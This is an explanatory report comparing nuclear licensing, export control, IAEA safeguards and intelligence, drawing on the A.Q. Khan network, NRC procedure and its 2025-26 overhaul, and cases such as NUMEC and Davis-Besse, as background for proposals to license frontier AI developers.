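# Nuclear Licensing, the A.Q. Khan Network and the Case for Licensing AI

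## What separates licensing from export control, safeguards and intelligence?

Under nuclear licensing, no one may run a reactor, enrich uranium or hold nuclear material without the government's permission, which it grants on conditions and can withdraw. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grants this permission. In January 2026 the country had 55 licensed nuclear power plants in operation, with 94 reactors (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). At least two resident inspectors work at each plant (NRC, 2026), and routine inspection takes thousands of hours per reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In March 2026 the commission voted for a leaner program that keeps the resident inspectors but, together with other changes made or proposed since 2025, cuts routine inspection by 38 percent, according to the NRC's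 *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

In October 2003 the United States had the BBC China, a German freighter bound for Libya, diverted to port, and investigators found several thousand parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The parts came from a network led by A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The resident inspectors at nuclear power plants had no part in finding the cargo. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that American and British intelligence agents learned of it and a US Navy ship escorted the freighter in. The technology and the law each partly explain why resident inspectors could watch the power plants but other officials had to find the ship.

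### Enrichment, for fuel and for bombs

Uranium atoms come in a lighter and a heavier kind. The lighter kind, uranium-235, splits easily and releases energy. It makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, but the usual reactor fuel needs 3 to 5 percent, so plants enrich uranium to raise the share. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment* describes how a plant does this by feeding uranium in the form of a gas into a fast-spinning cylinder called a gas centrifuge. The heavier molecules move toward the wall, the lighter ones collect near the center, and the slightly richer stream goes on to the next centrifuge in a long line.

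A uranium bomb needs the same isotope in a much higher concentration, commonly above 90 percent. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a country that has enriched uranium to 20 percent has already done about 90 percent of the work needed to make weapon-grade material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021). The center adds that a country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them for either purpose.

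The nuclear industry draws a firmer line between civil and military enrichment. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, weapons uranium has to come from plants specially designed to make it. That may be true of a plant's layout, but centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can also make weapons uranium. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) estimates that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Licensed American plants are kept to fuel grade partly by limits written into their licenses. A company that wants to enrich to as much as 20 percent, for new kinds of reactor fuel, may have a license whose possession limits do not allow it, as the NRC's *Enrichment of New Fuels* notes.

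A numerical limit in a license is useless against a plant nobody knows about, and centrifuge plants are easy to hide. Compared with a reactor or the huge plants used for an older enrichment method, a centrifuge plant uses little electricity, emits little that instruments can detect, and fits in a building that looks like any other factory. Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to find such a plant from a distance without already knowing where to look.

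### Four tools and their reach

Governments have four tools against the misuse of nuclear technology: licensing, export control, safeguards and intelligence. They differ in whom they address, and most of their other differences follow from that.

| Tool | Whom it addresses | What it can see | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic licensing | A company inside the country | The sites, staff and records that the license covers | Breach of conditions, up to loss of the license; operating without one |
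| Safeguards | A state | The material and sites that the state declares, and more if it has agreed to more | Nothing directly; the inspecting agency can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Export control | A seller | A sale across a border, and the buyer's account of the purpose | Export without permission, under the seller's national law |
| Intelligence and interdiction | People who conceal what they do | Whatever satellites, intercepts and informants turn up | The shipment, by seizure; punishing the people takes a law and a court |

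Licensing works on people who want a license. A company that plans an enrichment plant in the United States submits to a safety review, an environmental review and a hearing before an independent licensing board. According to the NRC, it may not bring in uranium gas until inspectors have checked the finished plant against the license. The company accepts this because the plant is worthless without a license. Other licensed operators and suppliers comply because they too would lose something if they lost their licenses. But a regulator has no routine reason to visit a building whose owner never applied for a license, and no authority over a building abroad.

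Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a basic agreement, the government declares its material and sites, and inspectors verify the declaration. Inspectors can detect misuse, ideally early enough for other governments to act, but they cannot stop it themselves. The agency can then refer the matter to the Security Council. It did so over Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

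Iraq had run a covert nuclear program alongside its declared one, which showed how much a basic safeguards agreement can miss. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to look for undeclared activities. The Arms Control Association describes the change as a move from accounting for known quantities of nuclear material to building a picture of a state's whole program.

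The Additional Protocol applies only to states that accept it, and even in those states verification is slow. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states, but for 61 it could reach that conclusion only about declared material. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, still reported the broader conclusion for 75 states, with 63 under evaluation.

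Access also depends on the government continuing to allow it. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi warned in September 2026 that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months, as Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that the agency had been unable to verify the program for longer, over a year. An American power company that shut out its inspectors would risk losing its license, but Iran holds no license that the IAEA could revoke.

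Export control rules require government permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Officials also call this permission a license, but it governs a transfer, and the authority that grants it loses most of its control over the goods once they have left. An operating license applies to an activity that may go on for decades at a known address.

*Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) shows how weak that hold can be. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 exporting governments as members, keeps two lists. The trigger list covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, which members export only to states that have all their nuclear material under safeguards. The other list covers dual-use goods, which have both ordinary and weapons-related uses. The only concrete condition for exporting these is that the recipient says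 where the item will go and what it is for, and promises not to misuse it. As of 2000, only the United States regularly checked afterward. The group cannot enforce its rules on its members, and each member decides for itself whether a sale looks risky.

Export control lists also do not cover everything, so catch-all controls are meant to cover unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use. In 2003 Germany stopped a shipment of aluminum tubing bound for North Korea. The tubing fell below the listed threshold, but officials had concluded that it was for centrifuges. As Blackford says, such controls need good intelligence and good enforcement, and newer supplier states may have neither.

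The effectiveness of export control is disputed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controllable materials. If so, states can get around export control by building their own. Blackford points out that the established suppliers have sold no complete enrichment plant since the 1970s, and that Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan if they had been able to buy openly. Kemp and Blackford can both be right, because Kemp's claim is about what states are able to do, and Iran and Libya chose to pay a smuggler for what, by his account, they could have made themselves. Export control at least pushed them toward a supplier that intelligence services could penetrate.

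Intelligence is the only one of the four that does not depend on an application, declaration or request. Interdiction, which means stopping and seizing a shipment in transit, usually depends on intelligence. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) lists satellites, intercepted signals, defectors, whistle-blowers and inspectors' observations among the sources of intelligence. The report concludes that existing methods could verify declarations at declared sites with high confidence, but that clandestine stocks and production posed the largest difficulty.

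The committee was nonetheless fairly hopeful about detecting hidden programs. It found that American agencies had generally learned of them early, though they often misjudged how far along the programs were. Wood and colleagues are more pessimistic because they are writing about the physical traces of a plant, whereas the committee also counts what informants reveal. An intelligence service that relies on informants will miss some things. For example, another consignment of centrifuge parts reached Libya in March 2004, five months after the seizure of the BBC China and with inspectors already at work there, according to an IAEA report carried by Business Recorder.

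### One vacuum pump

In a hypothetical case, a factory holds a license because it handles nuclear material, and it also builds vacuum pumps in another hall. Many ordinary industries buy such pumps, but so would anyone enriching uranium, because a centrifuge's rotor spins inside a vacuum casing, according to Centrus Energy's *Glossary*. One of the factory's pumps will end up in a secret enrichment plant.

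A licensing inspector can catch a pump on the factory floor only if the license, or the law behind it, covers pumps. The inspector is there to check nuclear material, and a pump contains none. Something similar happened in Malaysia, where Scomi Precision Engineering made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, including molecular pumps. According to Blackford, Malaysian police concluded that the parts seized on the ship BBC China fell outside the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act and that the firm had broken no Malaysian law.

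Export control can apply once a foreign buyer orders the pump. If the pump is on a control list, the factory must apply for an export license, and an official can compare the buyer's stated purpose with what other governments know about that buyer. If it is not listed, only a catch-all control applies, and only when the exporter has some reason for suspicion. An honest exporter who believes a false story will not alert the official, who then depends on warnings from elsewhere to catch the sale.

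If the sale goes through, the pump travels to a trading hub and leaves on a different ship. Sending goods through an intermediate country, known as transshipment, can hide their destination. The crate is now outside the exporting government's territory, but customs officers at the hub could open it. Until 2004 they often had little duty to do so; Blackford gives the United Arab Emirates as an example. That year, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to keep effective export and transshipment controls, but it did not specify which goods these should cover.

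Once the pump is at sea, stopping it depends on intelligence and interdiction. Authorities have to know which ship to stop, and the paperwork may not help. The centrifuge parts on the BBC China did not appear on the ship's manifest, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*.

Once the pump is running in the secret plant, safeguards inspectors might still find it. Under a basic agreement, they go where the state has declared nuclear material, and it has declared none here. An Additional Protocol would let them inspect the plant if they had grounds to suspect it. It would also let the IAEA ask the importing government to confirm deliveries of trigger-list equipment, which helps if the pump is a special nuclear model and the exporting state has reported the sale. Otherwise, finding the pump depends on an informant or other intelligence. The licensing authority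 could have stopped the pump only before it left the factory.

### License and registration

Some duties in this system look like licensing but are closer to registration. Under registration, people must tell the authorities who they are and what they do, but they do not need permission. A licensing official can refuse an activity or attach conditions before it starts, while an official who keeps a register learns that the activity exists and must find some other power to stop it.

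The Additional Protocol contains the nearest thing to a register here, although states report rather than companies. A government under the protocol must tell the IAEA about the manufacture of certain key items, such as centrifuge rotors, and about exports of trigger-list equipment. The IAEA does not approve or forbid the work, but it learns who can make what, since a state that declares rotor production also reveals that it has the necessary machines and know-how. In Blackford's view, being answerable for these reports also gives governments a reason to find out what their own workshops are doing.

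Registration burdens honest people less than licensing does, but gives the authorities less control over them. Both are weak against dishonest people because both rely on people coming forward. South Africa had an Additional Protocol in force, and a clandestine workshop had also operated there. Blackford judged that the country's export controls might still have missed even major transfers of trigger-list equipment, which the government then could not have reported. In an Asterisk essay, the nuclear-policy grantmaker Carl Robichaud makes a similar point about states that know and choose to keep quiet, arguing that a careful, patient cheater is likely to succeed.

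Several proposals would license the developers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Would such a license bind only the companies that apply for it, leaving export control and intelligence to deal with the illicit spread of models and the chips that run them?

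## How does a license control a nuclear operator?

American nuclear licensing starts from a ban. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful for anyone in the United States to make, acquire, possess, use, import or export a reactor, or a plant that produces material such as plutonium, without a license. The government's own military work is exempt. Anyone who willfully breaks the ban can go to prison for up to ten years.

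Commercial nuclear power in the United States began under this arrangement, so regulators never had to impose it on an industry that was already operating without it. According to a report by Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a research group, the first Atomic Energy Act, of 1946, gave a government commission control of the technology, and Congress brought in private companies when it revised the act in 1954. The NRC took over regulation of power plants in 1975.

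### From application to license

A company can apply for a construction permit and later an operating license, or for one license that combines them. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit any reactor technology. Congress had required it in a 2019 law, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favors new reactors.

Whichever route the company takes, it has to justify the plant in writing. The central document, the safety analysis, describes the site and the design and analyzes the "design-basis accidents" that the plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment. The company adds an environmental report, emergency and security plans, and evidence that it has the money and the staff. It submits the application under oath, and the NRC can later revoke a license over a false statement.

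NRC engineers then review the application, send the company written questions, run their own calculations and write up their conclusions in a safety evaluation. Part of their method goes back to two studies from the 1970s that Guerra and Khlaaf describe. A 1973 report set out defense in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between the fuel and the public. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of damage to the reactor core, of a release of radiation from the structures around it, and of illness or death among the people exposed. The NRC moved away from that study in 1979 because its data were uncertain and it had overlooked causes such as earthquakes and aging equipment, but the method survived. Reviewers now look at unlikely chains of failures as well as the accidents that designers planned for.

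People outside the review team also examine the application. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts established by the Atomic Energy Act, advises the commissioners on hazards. Neighbors, states and advocacy groups can ask for a contested hearing before licensing judges. To get one, they have to show that the plant affects them and raise a specific dispute, known as a contention. If they win, the applicant may have to change the design or accept a new condition.

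The Act requires a hearing for certain licenses even when nobody objects. The commissioners used to hold this mandatory hearing at the end of the review, to check the staff's work, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Exchange Monitor (2026) reported that, under a policy announced in June 2026, they hold it early in the review, when public input can be most useful. The public may benefit from this change, but the commissioners cannot use an early hearing to check a review that the staff have not finished.

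### Running under a license

An operating license sets the reactor's maximum power and usually lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by up to 20 years at a time. Technical specifications list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If a backup diesel generator fails, for example, the operator must repair it within a set time, three days in many licenses, or shut the reactor down, even without an order from the NRC. The operator needs a license amendment to make changes that significantly affect safety.

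The people who operate a reactor's controls also hold licenses. The NRC can revoke these for willful violations, among other grounds, under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Modification and revocation of licenses*. An operator who knowingly breaks the rules therefore risks their career, regardless of what happens to their employer.

Resident inspectors have offices at the plant and can enter most of it unannounced. They read control-room logs, watch tests of safety equipment and check whether staff have fixed the faults they recorded as fixed. They can check only a sample, since a plant has thousands of components. The NRC grades their findings by effect on risk, from green to red, and carries out more inspections at plants with bad grades.

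The NRC also depends on operators' own reports. An operator must notify the agency within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, and often has to send a written report within 60 days. Hiding an event is risky because the site has federal inspectors and several hundred employees who can talk to them.

Penalties rise with the severity of the violation. For a minor violation, the operator has to correct the problem. Fines can exceed $300,000 per violation per day, but a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes in $960,000 a day, assuming it sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. A shutdown order stops that income while most of the costs continue. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

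As a last resort, the NRC can revoke a license. The U.S. Code allows this for a material false statement in the application. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, the NRC can also revoke a license when an inspection or report reveals something that would have justified refusing it. The reactor's fuel still needs cooling and guarding after revocation, so the law also lets the NRC take back the nuclear material and, where it is critical to defense, security or public health, enter the plant and run it, with compensation for the owner.

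British operators have fewer fixed requirements to meet than American ones, but more to justify. A nuclear site in Britain has a license with 36 standard conditions, whether it is a power station or an enrichment plant. Many of these conditions require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for something, such as training or maintenance, without prescribing them. The operator must also convince the Office for Nuclear Regulation with a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

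### Licenses for material

A reactor license covers a machine at one address, but far more people need material licenses, which cover substances. American law divides these substances into source material, mainly natural uranium and thorium; special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and byproduct material, which includes the radioactive isotopes used in hospitals and factories. The license names the substance, the largest amount the holder may have, and the permitted places and uses. A hospital's application is much shorter than a power company's and often goes to a state agency, because most states have agreements with the NRC to license byproduct material and small amounts of the other two.

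The rules on byproduct material also mention registration, which sometimes involves more than notifying the authorities. The NRC can suspend or revoke a "registration certificate" on the same grounds as a license, according to CustomsMobile's *Modification and revocation of licenses and registration certificates*, so the holder needs the NRC's continuing permission.

Since 1990, American law has licensed enrichment plants under the rules for nuclear materials instead of those for reactors, so the license closest to A.Q. Khan's trade is one for special nuclear material. The regulation on FindLaw allows the NRC to revoke it on much the same grounds as a reactor license. At an enrichment plant, the NRC also needs to know whether any uranium has left the building.

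### Accounting for the material

At a reactor, accounting is mostly a matter of counting. The fuel comes in assemblies with serial numbers, and staff can check each one against a list. Enrichment and fuel plants handle uranium as gas, powder and scrap, so their staff have to weigh and sample it, and every measurement has an error. From time to time the plant takes a physical inventory and works out:

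inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that ought to be on hand. The closing stock is the amount that staff actually measure.

In an invented example, a plant begins with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, so it should have 520 kg left. Staff measure 518 kg:

500 + 300 − 280 − 518 = 2 kg

Two kilograms seem to be missing. But suppose the standard error of this result is 1.5 kg, meaning that measurement error alone typically shifts it by about that much. The difference is then only 1.3 standard errors. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a plant that had lost nothing would show an apparent gain or loss at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so nobody can tell the 2 kg from measurement error. The result does not rule out a real loss either, since it fits a true loss of 4 kg exactly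 as well as no loss.

If the plant investigates only when the difference exceeds two standard errors, here 3 kg, false alarms will occur at about 2 percent of inventories. But a thief who takes 3 kg will escape notice at that inventory half the time, and one who takes 5 kg about 9 percent of the time. Repeated thefts are easier to catch. If the same 2 kg shortfall appeared at four inventories in a row, and the errors were independent, the total would be 8 kg with a standard error of 3 kg (1.5 × √4). That is 2.7 standard errors, so the plant would have to explain it.

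Measurement error grows with the amount of material. A plant with ten times as much material and the same percentage precision would have a standard error of 15 kg. Even a real difference between the records and the measured stock may not be theft, because uranium collects in pipes and filters and leaves in waste. Plants therefore use guards, seals and cameras as well as accounting, since these can catch a thief in the act. Even so, material has gone missing from some licensed plants.

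### Why operators submit

Everything so far assumes a company that applies, answers the questions and lets the inspectors in. American operators do so partly because it would be hard not to. The country has only several dozen power plants and, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), 11 facilities that make or process fuel, so the government can station inspectors at every power plant. A reactor is also a large building connected to the grid, and its owner cannot move it to avoid an inspection.

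A nuclear plant is also a huge investment for its owner. The two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, which their owners have to recover over decades of selling electricity. Complying with the rules costs little compared with losing that income. The threat of this loss gives the NRC most of its power over a plant that is already running, and explains why its fines can be fairly modest.

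An operator's business partners have their own reasons to insist on a license. A fuel supplier must check that a customer's license covers the material before delivering it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires power reactor licensees to carry accident insurance and, in return, limits their liability. An unlicensed plant would have neither the insurance nor the liability limit, and banks would be unlikely to lend to it. Utilities and other large customers would not sign a long contract for electricity that the government could cut off at any time.

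These reasons are weaker for small users. E&E News reports that thousands of hospitals, universities and industrial firms use radioactive material. A gauge containing a radioactive source may be small enough to fit in a car and cost less than the car. An applicant who wants the source for a bad purpose has little to lose, which is one reason fraudulent applications are a concern for material licenses but hardly for reactor licenses.

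A commercial enricher needs a license because its customers are licensed power companies. A secret enrichment plant has no such need, because the government that wants its uranium for bombs is the only customer and insures the plant itself.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finalize them, according to its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide on a license renewal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. By May 2026 the NRC had finalized 5 of 27 planned rules. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s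 overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the NRC has finalized a rule that creates three tracks for contested hearings, which often took years. The agency aims to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Hearings start soon after the judges admit a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application.

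Another final rule lets companies whose designs the Energy Department or the War Department has already tested use the results in a commercial application. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. According to the NRC's introduction to the rule, the executive order had called for the NRC to review only risks that the departments had not already addressed. The final text seems to give the NRC more discretion than that.

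The NRC has also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel designs and other matters important to safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee will no longer have to review license renewals (Gayed, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, 2026). The NRC made the change through a direct final rule, a shortcut it may use when it considers a change noncontroversial (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). The committee's chairman supports the change, and comments are open until December 17, 2026.

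Many of the rule changes that would affect daily operation are still proposals. According to Martucci's *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (2026), one proposal would reduce the reporting of nonemergency events and loosen staffing rules for control rooms. The table shows the main changes as of early December 2026, with expected dates from Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1.

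| Part of the system | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory hearings | More flexible format | Final, in force since May 2026 |
| Government-tested designs | Applicants may rely on earlier test results | Final, October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Three tracks, earlier start | Final, October 2026 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews limited to novel or safety-significant matters | Direct final rule, open to comment |
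| Microreactors | Separate licensing rules for very small reactors | Proposed; final rule expected January 2027 |
| Plant security | Revised requirements | Proposed; final rule expected January 2027 |
| Environmental review | Narrower scope | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | End of the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |
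| Event reports and control-room staffing | Fewer reports, more flexible staffing | Proposed |

Supporters of the overhaul point mainly to delay. Approvals used to take several years, and the administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC has already become faster. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC completed its review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a reactor developer, in 18 months instead of the planned 27, partly because of "mundane" things such as disciplined project management and clear communication. This faster review supports the 18-month target, but it also suggests that the NRC could have gained much of the speed without rewriting the safety rules.

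The radiation proposal has drawn the loudest objections. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the principle that licensees keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) with a graded approach, and to raise dose limits for what plants release, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The public dose limit is 100 millirem a year, according to Fortune (2026), but for about fifty years the NRC has also asked licensees to follow ALARA because the risk from low doses is uncertain. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase from low doses is very hard to detect, as Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) explains.

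Nieh argues that ALARA gives designers of new reactors no fixed target, so they cannot know how much shielding will count as reasonable. Nieh also said that established plants should not expect major changes, according to American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Edwin Lyman disagrees in Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), warning that workers and the public could receive higher radiation doses so that the industry can save money. The steelworkers' union had already called the administration's directives a "dangerous rewriting of radiation safety rules," according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026).

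The savings would be small. The NRC estimates them at about $9.5 million a year across power, medicine and research, according to *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard* (2026). Even if power plants received all of it, that would be about $100,000 per reactor, so the change probably will not affect existing plants much. It could matter more at new reactors, where shielding left out of the design is hard to add later.

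A license controls an operator only if the regulator is willing to refuse or withdraw it, so the dispute over the NRC's independence matters more for licensing than any single rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly by requiring it to get White House approval for changes in regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf, who link the push for speed to AI companies' demand for electricity, expect political pressure to lead regulators to tolerate more risk. Nieh rejects the charge that the NRC's independence is compromised and told Murphy that it still makes and owns its decisions. The approval requirement leaves individual licenses to the commissioners, but Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The clearest test of Nieh's claim would be an application that the White House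 wants approved but the NRC's engineers consider unsafe.

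## How reliably has licensing worked on those it covers?

No American power company is known to have diverted fuel from a licensed reactor to make weapons. Licensing is only part of the reason. Fresh reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and used fuel is so radioactive that stealing it without heavy shielding could kill the thief. A power company also has nothing to gain from a bomb. American power companies probably would not have diverted their fuel even under much weaker rules.

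Even licensed companies have had gaps in their records of nuclear material. In 2000 the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut reported that it could not find two used fuel rods. Workers had removed them from their numbered assemblies in 1972. Investigators thought someone had probably shipped the rods to a waste site by mistake, and the NRC fined the company $288,000.

A domestic license does little when the government itself wants the material. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Indian government ran the reactor, so no Indian regulator was going to stop it from using the plutonium this way.

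### Safety at power reactors

An operator with no interest in bombs can still run a plant badly. In the worst accident at an American power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation, and about half of the core melted. The building around the reactor held in most of the radiation. About two million people nearby received an average dose of roughly 1 millirem, a hundredth of the NRC's annual limit for a member of the public. No American power reactor has had a core melt since.

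That makes one large core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated about one per 20,000 reactor-years. If that estimate was right, 4,000 reactor-years would bring 0.2 core melts on average, with about an 18 percent chance of at least one. A single accident is compatible with the estimate, but a rate five times as high would fit better. The safety record is good, but it contains too few accidents to estimate the rate precisely.

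Japan's record is worse. Tokyo Electric Power held licenses for the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. A parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. The licenses gave poor protection because the regulators had been unwilling to put pressure on the company.

### Missing uranium at Apollo

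The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania, under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated the industry before the NRC. More than 300 kg of uranium-235 went missing from the plant between 1957 and 1978, according to *The NUMEC Affair* (Mattson). In 1965 the company came up short on material meant for a nuclear-powered rocket, according to *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017). In 1966 the AEC found a gap of about 200 kg between the uranium-235 supplied to the plant and the amount returned in products. Known processing losses explained roughly half of that, leaving about 200 pounds (90 kg) unexplained, enough for several bombs.

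Suspicion fell on Israel, which was secretly developing nuclear weapons. NUMEC's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had business there, and Israeli intelligence officers visited the plant in 1968. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014), former NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky and former NRC official Mattson write that the evidence persuaded them that Israel stole the uranium. Gilinsky goes further in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, writing that the theft is beyond reasonable doubt. In a newspaper interview reproduced by IRmep, a research group critical of pro-Israel advocacy, Shapiro denied any theft and called the dealings with Israel legitimate.

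There are also innocent explanations for the missing uranium. Uranium seeped into the walls and floors of every such plant, and lax standards at 20 commercial sites produced an apparent loss of 995 kg between 1952 and 1968, according to History News Network's *Did Israel steal uranium from a town in Pennsylvania in the 1960s?* That averages about 50 kg per site. NUMEC's losses were unusually large, but some loss was normal in the industry. Thomas reports that the missing material may lie in the company's old waste dump, and that investigators found no hard evidence of diversion.

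The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the affair in 1978 and found that no investigation had reached a definitive answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. Theft by Israel is plausible but unproven. The case for it is stronger on motive and opportunity than on physical proof, and part of it rests on CIA findings that the government has not fully released.

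Licensing failed at Apollo whether Israel took the missing uranium or it went into drains and waste. In the first case, the AEC missed the theft of several bombs' worth, and in the second, it had licensed a plant that could not account for its uranium. To make companies careful, the AEC then relied heavily on charging them for any uranium they lost, and NUMEC paid about $1.1 million. A bill of that size might persuade a company to fix its leaks, but it would not deter a government that wanted a bomb and could cover the cost. The AEC tightened its rules on accounting and guarding in the following years.

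### False statements at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, had far more to lose than NUMEC, and it still misled its regulator. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The agency considered Davis-Besse one of the plants most at risk and wanted it inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy replied that earlier inspections gave no cause for alarm and asked to wait until its next refueling, in spring. NRC staff had already drafted a shutdown order, but the agency agreed to let the plant run until February 16, 2002.

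In March 2002, during the shutdown, workers found a football-sized hole in the lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the vessel, and only the emergency systems could have kept the core from melting.

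FirstEnergy's earlier inspections had been incomplete because hardened acid deposits hid parts of the lid. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about these inspections, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had separately fined it $5.45 million. Juries convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor. The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost the company about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity.

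The threat of lost income normally encourages an operator to comply, but here it also gave the company a reason to hide the problem. The delay from December 31 to February 16 allowed 47 more days of operation. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a reactor of about 900 megawatts would earn about $40 million in that time. An operator that expects the regulator to order a shutdown if it learns of a problem can gain a lot by hiding it, at least for a while.

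The NRC was partly responsible for the failure. Its inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed the corrosion. Rust had clogged air filters inside the reactor building for years, yet the NRC kept rating the plant a good performer. Resident inspectors were on site throughout, but they checked only samples of the operator's work and could not see the lid clearly themselves.

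Davis-Besse was not an isolated case, because Tokyo Electric Power admitted in the same year that it had falsified inspection records at its reactors. Still, workers found the hole at Davis-Besse during an inspection that the NRC had demanded. The agency used its power over the licensee late and after making concessions, but it acted before an accident and knew exactly whom to punish.

### Sham companies

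Someone who lies to get a license has no plant to lose if caught. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested three times whether it could get radioactive material under false pretenses, publishing the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022. The tests involved licenses for material used in ordinary industrial equipment. This material could not produce a nuclear explosion, but the concern was that it could be used in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with conventional explosives.

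The IAEA ranks quantities of radioactive material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. GAO mostly sought quantities in category 3. Handling such a quantity for several hours could cause permanent injury, but even days or weeks of exposure would be unlikely to kill, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

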